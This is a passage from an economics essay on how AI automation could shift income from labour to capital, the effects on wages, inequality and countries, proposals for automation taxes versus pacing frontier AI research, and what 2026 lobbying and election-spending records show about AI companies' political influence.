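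New tasks have historically made up for much of the displacement by automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.7% a year and new tasks added only 0.35%. They inferred these effects from the part of each industry's change in labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, counting falls as displacement and rises as new tasks. They would therefore also count a fall caused by rising monopoly profits as displacement.

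Most Americans work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to research by David Autor and colleagues cited in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026). Much of the disagreement about AI is over how far new kinds of work would help workers in future. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if AI brings no new tasks and at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones.

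Korinek and Suh (2024) give a reason for pessimism in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They point out that a new job such as writing prompts for AI is a new combination of old mental operations, in this case deciding what you want, drafting, reading the result and trying again. An AI that can do all of these can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

### What more capital does to the shares

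Automation changes what capital can do. Owners can also accumulate more of the capital they already have, and economists often describe the effect on income shares with this formula:

capital share / labour share = (α / (1 − α)) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. If we scale K/L so that it starts at 1, α is capital's share of income at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily capital can replace labour in production.

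Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and labour with 60%, a ratio of 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2 and the ratio rises to 1.06, so capital's share rises to about 51%. If σ is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25 and the ratio falls to 0.37, so capital's share falls to about 27%. If σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change. When σ is below 1, capital depends on workers to be useful, so a large increase in capital makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable.

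Wages more than double in both cases. Under the production function behind the formula, output per worker rises 2.9-fold and wages rise 2.3-fold when σ is 1.25, while output per worker rises 2.2-fold and wages rise 2.6-fold when σ is 0.8. Wages can therefore rise even when labour's share of income falls. They could fall when AI takes over tasks, which works like a rise in α.

Most estimates put σ below 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The review found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. But the newest of those studies dates from 2017, and the estimates describe machines that needed people to run them, so they can't be used to determine σ for machines that run without people.

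### If AI can do every job

Korinek and Suh model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and automation starts with the tasks that need the least. If the stock of machines stays the same, automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, and then lowers them.

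Wages can collapse well before AI can do every task. Workers earn more than machines earn their owners only while there are enough tasks that machines can't do. If automation advances faster than new machines are built, displaced workers crowd into the remaining human tasks, and eventually some have to do work that machines can also do, for the same amount a machine earns its owner. With Korinek and Suh's starting values and no new machines, this happens once machines can do about 82% of tasks. By then the wage has fallen from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5.

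They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
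| Burst | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, once AI can do every task, the economy grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. Wages recover in the burst scenario because owners keep investing until machines are again plentiful relative to the workers needed for the hard tasks. If some tasks always remain for people, wages keep growing in the long run as long as automation removes less than about 18% of those tasks each year. That threshold depends on the savings behaviour assumed in the model, so it is not an estimate for the real economy.

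Workers do worse when the model includes a resource such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add one that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years labour has lost its scarcity value.

Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed*, but equally pessimistic about labour's share of income. Restrepo, who discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AGI arrives and computing power keeps growing without limit. In this scenario, computers do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in hospitality or the arts.

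Nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. If the computing needed to replace an accountant costs $50,000 a year, an accountant can earn at most that much. As computing power grows, total output grows with it but the limit on pay stays the same, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

This could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ or more. At the low figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, so total computing power would have to grow about 8,000-fold just to match them. At that point labour could still get up to half of all income. It would get less if a computer could do a person's job with far less computing power than a brain uses, which seems quite possible and is consistent with these figures.

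Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI, though individual workers can still lose. If some workers set up a zone without AGI and produced what they used to produce, they would earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy the outside world must pay workers as a group at least that much.

In Korinek and Suh's model, workers end up earning much less than they started with. This result differs from Restrepo's because the models make different assumptions about what workers need to do their old jobs. Restrepo's economy before AGI uses only human skill, so people can move to the AGI-free zone and keep doing those jobs. Korinek and Suh's workers use machines from the start, and full automation roughly triples the cost of using one because owners can earn so much from machines elsewhere. Workers who moved to the zone would have to pay that price, which would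 take most of their old wage. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources. Real workers need buildings, land and energy, so I would not count on the guarantee.

### Who would own the machines

If everyone owned the same amount of capital, a shrinking labour share would not make anyone poorer than their neighbours. Trammell and Patel's essay is about what happens when ownership is as unequal as it is now. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Tools such as hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, they pushed their own returns down and other people's wages up. Advanced AI and robots would end this effect because they could use the tools in place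 of workers.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of it, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house earns nothing extra from automation. Trammell and Patel therefore think the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 even before the rich pull further ahead by saving more. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

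In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may well raise capital's share of income, but argues that a rise to 100% requires much stronger assumptions than a rise from 30% to 70%. Unless AI can replace people perfectly, owners would have to keep accumulating capital forever for capital to take all income, and they will do that only if it always earns enough to be worth buying.

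Fast progress makes this harder because it makes equipment obsolete. Suppose investors want a 4% return on a $100,000 robot. If the robot loses 10% of its value in a year, it has to earn $14,000 that year. If better robots come out and it loses 40%, it has to earn $44,000.

The point about obsolescence is a good one, but it does little to weaken Trammell and Patel's argument in their main scenario, where AI can replace people perfectly. Albrecht mostly sets that scenario aside, and writes that labour would then be worthless. In Korinek and Suh's model, labour would still have value, since people would earn what a machine earns. Albrecht's argument is strongest for the decades in which some work still needs people. During that time, the kind of capital tax Trammell and Patel want could discourage investment and so reduce wages.

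In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects instead to the essay's unstated assumptions, including that humans stay in control and that today's property rights survive. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) states the second assumption explicitly, saying that people and AI systems might both accumulate capital as long as the AI respects what people own.

### Why the effects might be smaller, or reach more people

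In 2024 Acemoglu used the task model to predict that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work he expected AI to affect within the decade, about 4.6%, by how much he expected it to cut the cost of that work, about 14%. Both inputs came from early studies of chatbots and similar tools, and they now look far too low. The method still works with new inputs. If AI affects 40% of work and cuts its cost by 30%, the gain is 12%.

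A small productivity gain may not raise total wages, because a slight fall in labour's share of income can offset it. If labour starts with 60% of income, a fall in its share to 59.6% cancels out a productivity gain of 0.66%. Acemoglu expected AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income.

A more durable reason for optimism for workers is that people remain scarce when everything else becomes plentiful. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, AI's share of income rises at first and then falls back if the economy still depends on human thinking. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even after full automation becomes possible if there are enough "nostalgic jobs", which are jobs that society reserves for humans, such as priest or judge.

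Trammell works through a stronger version in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and from human services such as live concerts, L, according to

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In one model, machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but people will pay less for each additional one. If labor (L) stays at 1, human services get 9% of spending when capital (K) is 1, 52% when it is 5, and almost 99% when it is 10.

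Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will happen, because many other things will stay scarce too, including beaches, minerals and patented products. People will also keep buying things that help them beat rivals, such as legal services, advertising and weapons, all of which AI could supply. Time is limited as well, and anyone who spends an evening at a concert misses the astonishing entertainment that machines could offer instead. All of arts, entertainment and recreation makes up only 1.1% of US output today, and wages are barely half of that. I find the argument about time the most convincing because it gets stronger as people get richer.

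### Among workers, between wages and capital, and between countries

People who argue about AI and inequality often mean different kinds of inequality, and AI could widen one while narrowing another. For example, if AI replaces lawyers but not plumbers, wages become more equal, while the AI's owners get income that used to go to lawyers.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models how AI affects the wages of three groups of workers. The wages of workers whom AI can replace fall along with the price of AI. The wages of workers who complement AI grow faster than the economy, while those of workers whose work is tied to producing other goods grow at the same rate as the economy. In this model, the wage gap between complementary and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. Retraining would therefore help the person who retrains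 but would not narrow the gap.

The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has the economy 32% larger by 2030. In all the scenarios, wages for office and other cognitive work grow more slowly than they would without AI, and other wages grow faster. Since cognitive work tends to pay better, this could make wages more equal for a while. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, wages become less equal in the long run, as they keep growing for a shrinking group of superstars while most workers lose out.

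Restrepo adds that if computing power limits automation, workers have time to move from one task to another. If algorithms limit it, each breakthrough can cut a whole profession's pay at once, while people in jobs that AI can't yet do earn a temporary premium.

If income shifts from wages to capital, the effect on households depends on who owns shares, and the effect on countries depends on where those owners live. Poor countries have been catching up partly because imported machines and methods can make their many workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once capital can produce without workers. A country's income would then depend on how much capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

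Countries that import AI could still do well before that point. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a small country that rents all the capital it wants at a fixed world price. Since owners of capital can't charge more there than elsewhere, competition passes the savings from automation on to the country's workers, at least while some tasks still need them. Capital's share of output can rise at the same time. If foreigners own that capital, their income counts towards the country's GDP but leaves the country.

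### Whether the gains reach customers

The fixed price matters a great deal in that model because an AI company with no serious competitors could set its own price and keep most of the gains as economic rent, meaning earnings above what was needed to create the service.

Suppose a lab spends $20 billion to train a model that will do 10 billion office tasks, each of which uses $1 of computing. People used to do these tasks for $10 each. The lab has to charge $3 per task to cover its costs, including training. If several labs have equally good models, competition pushes the price towards $3 and customers save $7 per task. If only one lab has such a model, it can charge $9. It then earns $60 billion in economic rent, and customers save $1 per task.

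The workers lose the tasks at either price, but the productivity effect is much smaller at $9. At that price, a brilliant technology has the effect of a so-so one for everyone except its owner. The owner will spend or invest the $60 billion, which employs some people, but prices barely fall. Even at $3, the savings reach the public only if the lab's customers also compete with each other. An insurer without competitors could use cheap AI to process claims without lowering its premiums.

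However, competition also lowers what people can charge for doing these tasks by hand. They can charge almost $9 if the AI costs $9, but no more than $3 if it costs $3. These workers also benefit as customers when AI is cheaper, but many of them will lose more in earnings than they gain from lower prices.

Rent can also go to a company other than the one that sells the model. If labs compete fiercely but chips are scarce, the chip maker may collect most of it. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, then ordinary ones once there is enough of it, although they warn that the adjustment may take a long time. Building more chips and data centres would reduce this kind of rent, but it would have less effect on rent from a patent, a trade secret or a licence that competitors can't get. Open-weight models probably limit rent more than anything else, because any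 number of companies can run the same model and compete on price.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero even under perfect competition, because there is so much more computing power than there are people. Breaking up a monopoly lowers prices for customers without giving them any capital.

How much a household gains from lower prices depends on what it buys. If AI halves the price of things that make up 30% of a household's spending, the same pay buys about 18% more. If its pay also falls by 15%, the household can buy exactly what it bought before.

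## How a slowdown could change inequality, and how inequality could change the politics of a slowdown

Workers can lose from a fast transition to AI even if AI would eventually make them better off, because changing occupation takes years. Suppose AI will eliminate 240,000 of the million jobs in an occupation, and 30,000 workers retire or move to other work each year. If the jobs disappear over eight years, employers can make the whole reduction by not replacing people who leave. If they disappear over two years, only 60,000 people will have left by choice, so about 180,000 lose their jobs.

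Stretching the transition beyond eight years doesn't help these workers any further. A slow transition still eliminates the same 240,000 jobs, but the loss falls on young people, who have to choose other careers. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles observe in VoxEU that during many earlier changes, older workers kept their jobs and their children adapted. They think automation may now be too fast for that.

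The 3% is realistic. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) infer from American wage data that people in automated routine jobs, such as clerical and production work, moved to unaffected jobs at a rate of only 2.7% a year after 1985. They add 2% a year for one generation replacing the next. At the combined rate, about 146,000 people would lose their jobs in the two-year case.

What happens to displaced workers depends partly on how many a country can retrain at once. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models a retraining system that can handle at most about 2.6% of the workforce a year, and compares two speeds of AI adoption. AI eventually takes over the same amount of work in both cases, but adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slower case and 4.4 years in the faster one. In the faster case, the queue for retraining is longer, more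 people give up, and 26% of displaced workers lastingly leave the labour force, compared with 8% in the slower case. Even at the peak of the slower transition, each additional lost job costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

In this model, the faster transition is worthwhile only if AI raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by 12% if time outside work is given no value. Acemoglu's 2024 forecast of 0.66% is below both thresholds. If AI cut the cost of 40% of work by 30%, the gain would be 12%, which exceeds the first threshold and only just meets the second. With the largest retraining system that Levy Yeyati considers, the first threshold falls to 3.4%, so training more people at once can partly substitute for a slowdown.

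### The case for a temporary tax on automation

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) focuses on displaced workers who expect their income to recover but can't borrow against it in the meantime. Employers have little reason to consider that automating cuts these workers' incomes just when the workers are shortest of money, so they ignore it. The best policy in the model is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, reaches 7% after a decade and fades out by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level.

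The tax gives workers in the automated occupations a benefit equivalent to 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. The tax is worthwhile because the government in the model can't fully compensate the workers automation hurts directly. Giving them the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker.

The 2022 working paper by Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times the published figure. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *经济学家研究指出过度自动化导致效率失灵，Anthropic引证主张放缓AI研发* (2026), still repeats the old number. According to the commentary, Anthropic cited the paper in 2025 when it suggested a tax on automation. The commentary then treats the paper as an argument for slowing frontier research, which is a different policy.

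*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) relies on age instead of borrowing. People in its model choose a routine or a non-routine occupation before they start work and can never switch. Taxing robots supports the wages of routine workers who chose before robots became cheap. In the paper's 2020 revision, the best tax is 5.1% in the first decade, 2.2% in the second and 0.6% in the third. It then drops to zero because those workers have all retired and the government wants young people to choose non-routine occupations.

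In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2022) make a case for a robot tax that doesn't depend on a transition. In their model, the government can tax high incomes but can't tax people with the same income differently based on the kind of work they do. A robot tax gets around this limit by narrowing pay gaps before income tax applies. Using estimates of how robots had affected American wages, their 2022 draft put the best tax at 3.78% to 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) gives the later range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects wages less.

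Lehr and Restrepo calculate the highest tax rates, which start at 7% to 16% depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks. They estimate that without a tax, the automation of routine jobs left the affected workers worse off by the equivalent of 1% to 3% of their consumption and everyone else better off by about 8%. The best tax would turn the workers' loss into a small gain and reduce everyone else's gain by one or two percentage points.

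All these estimates come from industrial robots and office software, which left plenty of other work for people to move to. If AI takes over most cognitive work at once, a slower transition gives people more time, but they may have no other work to move to. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) comes closer to that situation, finding that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs.

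*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds the effect of layoffs on sales. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, and if there are ten firms, each loses only a tenth of the sales that its own automation destroys. The proposed tax would charge each firm for the other nine tenths. This argument is weaker if the owners of AI spend what the workers would have spent.

### Why a tax is better for workers than slower progress

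Most of these models support a tax on using AI rather than slower progress in AI. Suppose a worker does a task for $100 and a machine can do it for $80. A $10 tax raises the machine's cost to $90, which supports the worker's wage, and the government can hand the $10 back to the public. If the technology instead improves more slowly and the machine costs $90 to run, the wage gets the same support, but the extra $10 is spent on running the machine and the government has nothing to hand back.

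Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if the technology behind routine-job automation had advanced 50% more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax on automation. With the best tax in place, faster progress always helps, because a government can use the tax to slow adoption as much as it likes. The 2018 version of Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* similarly concludes that technological progress is "always welcome".

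The 0.42% comes from automation that unfolded over two decades, so it may not apply to AI. In Lehr and Restrepo's theory, slower progress can help if governments don't tax automation, displaced workers fall far behind and take a long time to move to other jobs, and the technology improves most in its early years. AI might meet these conditions. A tax would still be better if Congress would pass one.

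### How much pacing would slow job losses

All of these models are about adoption, whereas pacing would slow frontier research and leave companies free to use the AI they already have. The July statement by lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), doesn't mention jobs.

Pacing could even speed up adoption for a while. If a rule limits the computing power labs use for research, they can serve customers with the spare chips, and the price of existing models may fall. An insurer might then replace its claims handlers with AI sooner.

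How much pacing protects workers also depends on how quickly companies adopt new models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that experts disagree about this. One camp expects adoption to be almost seamless, in which case slowing frontier development would slow job losses too. Another thinks that unreliable models and the difficulty of reorganising companies will hold adoption back for years. If they are right, near-term job losses would come mostly from existing models, which pacing would not affect.

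Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by roughly four months. In the example of the million workers, if a four-month delay only postpones the transition, 180,000 people still lose their jobs, but four months later. If the delay instead stretches the transition from 24 months to 28, another 10,000 people leave voluntarily and 170,000 lose their jobs.

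A postponement helps more if workers know what is coming. When workers in Lehr and Restrepo's model can save, the best tax holds off almost all automation for the first four or five years, so that people can build up savings or find other work. Four months is too short to do much of either. A capability threshold that held for several years could help workers substantially, but a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would do little to limit inequality.

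### Waiting because the damage might be permanent

Another economic argument for delay doesn't depend on displaced workers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting AI gradually because it may turn out to be harmful and some industries may be unable to stop using it. Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance of a disaster. If there is one, it happens after 20 years on average, and half the industries using AI at that point can't stop.

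Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster is slight evidence that AI is safe. After 20 such years, the probability that a disaster is still to come has fallen from 20% to about 8%. The best time to take to reach full adoption is about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower here when progress is faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

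Acemoglu and Lensman include mass unemployment in their list of possible damages, but their model has a single representative household, so no group can gain at another's expense. Their reasoning is much closer to the labs' safety case than the robot-tax models are, although, like those models, it concerns adoption. It also assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. If they have to use or study advanced systems to learn about it, they learn less from a long delay.

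### Who could lose from a slowdown

A slowdown could make the leading lab's profits last longer. Suppose the lab earns $500 million a month in economic rent until a competitor matches its best model, which normally takes three months. If a rule halves every lab's speed, the competitor needs six months, and the leader's owners collect another $1.5 billion from customers. A fixed capability threshold would bring prices down sooner, since it lets competitors catch up. People who worry about entrenched leaders therefore have more reason to object to waiting periods than to thresholds.

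If investors came to expect lower profits, AI shares would fall. The richest tenth of households own almost all American corporate equity, as Beraja and Zorzi point out, so the fall would immediately make wealth more equal without raising any worker's earnings.

Slower progress also delays the benefits of better models. *The right way to regulate AI*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, raises this objection to a pause but accepts that a pause may still be advisable. The delay could be hardest on people who can't afford a private tutor, a lawyer or a good doctor, since they have the most to gain from a cheap substitute. Existing models can already provide some of this help, and a slowdown would not take them away. It also would not lengthen the years that new drugs spend in clinical trials.

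Some of the harm from delay would remain. If a better model led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, a four-month delay would mean about 33,000 more deaths. But reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one in 240,000 would save the same number of lives on average. Anyone who thinks pacing reduces that chance by even a hundredth of a percentage point will accept the delay. People who reject it because they think the danger is imaginary disagree with them about the risk far more than about the value of medicine.

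A slowdown could help or hurt poorer countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects rich countries to benefit from AI sooner, and warns that cheap automation at home could give them less reason to send service work abroad. A slowdown would give a call-centre worker in Manila more time to adapt, but a patient in a district without a doctor might wait longer for good automated advice.

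Poorer countries would also have little say in the rules, since Amodei's plan starts with labs in democracies and then moves on to China. China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America can slow its research and keep its lead because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If so, a slowdown would do little to change who owns the computing power, and countries with few chips would keep buying AI from countries with many.

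### How the gains from AI could buy political influence

Inequality may in turn affect whether a slowdown happens and what form it takes. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology has made most people richer only when it increased demand for workers and workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains. In early industrial Britain, output grew for decades while real wages barely changed. Wages rose strongly later in the nineteenth century, when new industries needed more workers, and unions and wider voting rights gave them more power.

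Acemoglu and Johnson think elites get their way largely through persuasion. Their main example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who became so famous for building the Suez Canal that investors trusted his plan for a sea-level canal in Panama. The project collapsed after about 20,000 workers died. AI executives have the same kind of prestige, and they use it on both sides of the pacing debate. Acemoglu and Johnson mainly want to steer technology towards tools that make workers more productive, which a government could do at any pace of AI development.

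Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a more drastic argument in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025), which compares AI to oil. Rulers who live off oil revenue don't need an educated, productive population to tax, and some of them neglect their people. If AI does the work, governments and companies might likewise stop needing citizens and investing in them.

Norway became rich from oil without this happening because it already had strong democratic institutions. Drago and Laine accept that the curse can be avoided, so a country's institutions when the money arrives matter a great deal. They want to spread AI widely and build defences against its misuse that don't require central control. A slowdown run by a few labs and a federal agency might reduce the danger of accidents but give those labs and that agency more of the power that Drago and Laine fear.

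Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) without assuming that anybody, human or AI, sets out to seize power. People influence the economy by working and by spending. If their wages shrink, they can no longer threaten to strike, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that keeps employing people anyway loses business to competitors that don't. The growing AI sector can then use its money to shape laws, which makes it harder for people to vote themselves a larger share of the gains.

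If most households held substantial shares in AI companies, they would keep their spending power after losing their wages. People also keep their votes when they lose their jobs, though they may find it harder to influence governments.

The incentive to protect gains from AI would grow with the gains. Suppose a law would take a tenth of the industry's economic rent. If the rent is $20 billion a year, cutting the law's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $20 million a year to the owners. If the rent grows to $500 billion, the same cut is worth $500 million a year, but lobbyists' fees will not have risen 25-fold. This is a reason to pass rules early, although companies have historically spent far less on politics than such sums would justify.

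Rich AI companies might use their influence to get a slowdown that suits the leading labs, rather than to oppose one. Such a slowdown might include a waiting period but no tax on automation and no capability threshold.

Fast job losses could also create an organised opposition. When 180,000 people in one occupation lose their jobs within two years, they know what they have lost and may have a union, whereas young people who never get hired during a slow transition don't know they would have had those jobs. By Olson's logic about concentrated losses, political demand to slow AI down may therefore be stronger when AI displaces workers faster.

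### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known evidence that American policy follows the preferences of the well-off is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. After allowing for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, they found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect.

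Other political scientists dispute this. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the rich and of the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the original method tends to underestimate the middle class's influence.

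Gilens and Page had already acknowledged that ordinary people often get what they want. They argued that this happens because affluent people usually want the same thing, so a government that listened only to the affluent would produce the same pattern. That is a fair reply about the 90% of cases where the two groups agree, but it doesn't explain why the rich did so little better in the other 10%. The study is decent evidence that the views of the affluent matter, but it offers only weak support for the claim that nobody else's do.

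Gilens and Page's study is also easy to misapply to AI. Its "affluent" are people at the 90th percentile of income, who earned about $146,000 in 2012. They are more likely to be lawyers, managers or software engineers than founders of AI companies, and most of them live mainly on their pay. AI threatens many of their jobs. If they come to fear it, the group whose opinions Gilens and Page found most influential could want a slowdown that the owners of AI oppose.

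## What lobbying and election spending records show

American law requires companies to disclose part of their political spending. The records are good evidence of how much AI companies and their owners spent in 2026 and which candidates they backed. They are much weaker evidence of where companies stand on a slowdown, because a company lobbying for one fills in the same form in the same way as a company lobbying against it.

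### How the records work

In the United States, a company that employs its own lobbyists and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying has to file quarterly reports. Each report gives the company's total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the issues and bills its lobbyists worked on and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. The company doesn't have to state its position, break down the total by issue or name the officials its lobbyists contacted. If a company reports $2 million and lists copyright, cloud computing and AI safety, an outsider can't tell how much it spent on safety.

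The law counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally calls a senator spends far less time than that. Outside lobbying firms also file a report for each client. The client's own total should already include the firm's fees, so adding the two counts some money twice.

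In public reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), super PACs name everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year and state which candidate each ad campaign supported or opposed. The reports don't show which policy the committee had in mind. When a donor is a non-profit, the public usually can't see where the money originally came from, because non-profits usually don't have to name their own donors.

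Companies have to join the EU Transparency Register before they can meet European commissioners or other senior officials. Each year they report roughly what they spent on influencing EU institutions, as a range rather than an exact figure. The European Commission also publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, which American lobbying reports don't include. The register doesn't cover the lobbying of national governments, which have a large say in EU law.

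### What companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

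POGO's 22% implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the company totals in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added reports from outside lobbying firms, which would count some fees twice. The growth in spending is better established than the total. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.97 million in the second. It had no federal lobbyists before 2024.

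Issue One's second-quarter figures also don't show whether companies spent more on lobbying for pacing or against it. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders have all endorsed some form of pacing, spent about $11.5 million between them. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders oppose a coordinated slowdown, spent about $7.2 million. But the quarter ended four weeks before lab employees published their July statement, and all six companies also lobby on many other issues. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

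Knowing which issue a company lobbied on doesn't reveal its position either. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that export controls were a focus of Anthropic's lobbying that quarter. Anthropic wants tighter controls and Nvidia wants looser ones, but both could describe their lobbying as work on "export controls."

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counts lobbyists instead of dollars, using five years of lobbying reports that mention artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. It found that 3,570 people lobbied on at least one of these topics in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 people and 11% in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, had the most with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55; Nvidia had 28.

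The method misses a lobbyist who worked on data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure", as Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge. It also counts a hospital's lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year spent mostly on Medicare. Most of the lobbying came from outside the technology industry, so the 26% is a better measure of how many businesses AI affects than of the AI companies' strength. Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, and they blame the surge in lobbyists for holding back federal rules. Their count can't establish that, since lobbyists also arrive when Congress becomes interested in a subject.

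Dollar estimates for AI lobbying as a whole have the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Nobody has to divide a lobbying fee between issues, so any such figure depends on how much of a contract covering several issues the analyst attributes to AI.

The European figures cover digital policy in general. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up the register's entries in October 2025 and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. It employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists. Meta declared the most, at €10 million. In Washington, Meta spent about $19 million in the first nine months of 2026.

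### Leading the Future and the crypto model

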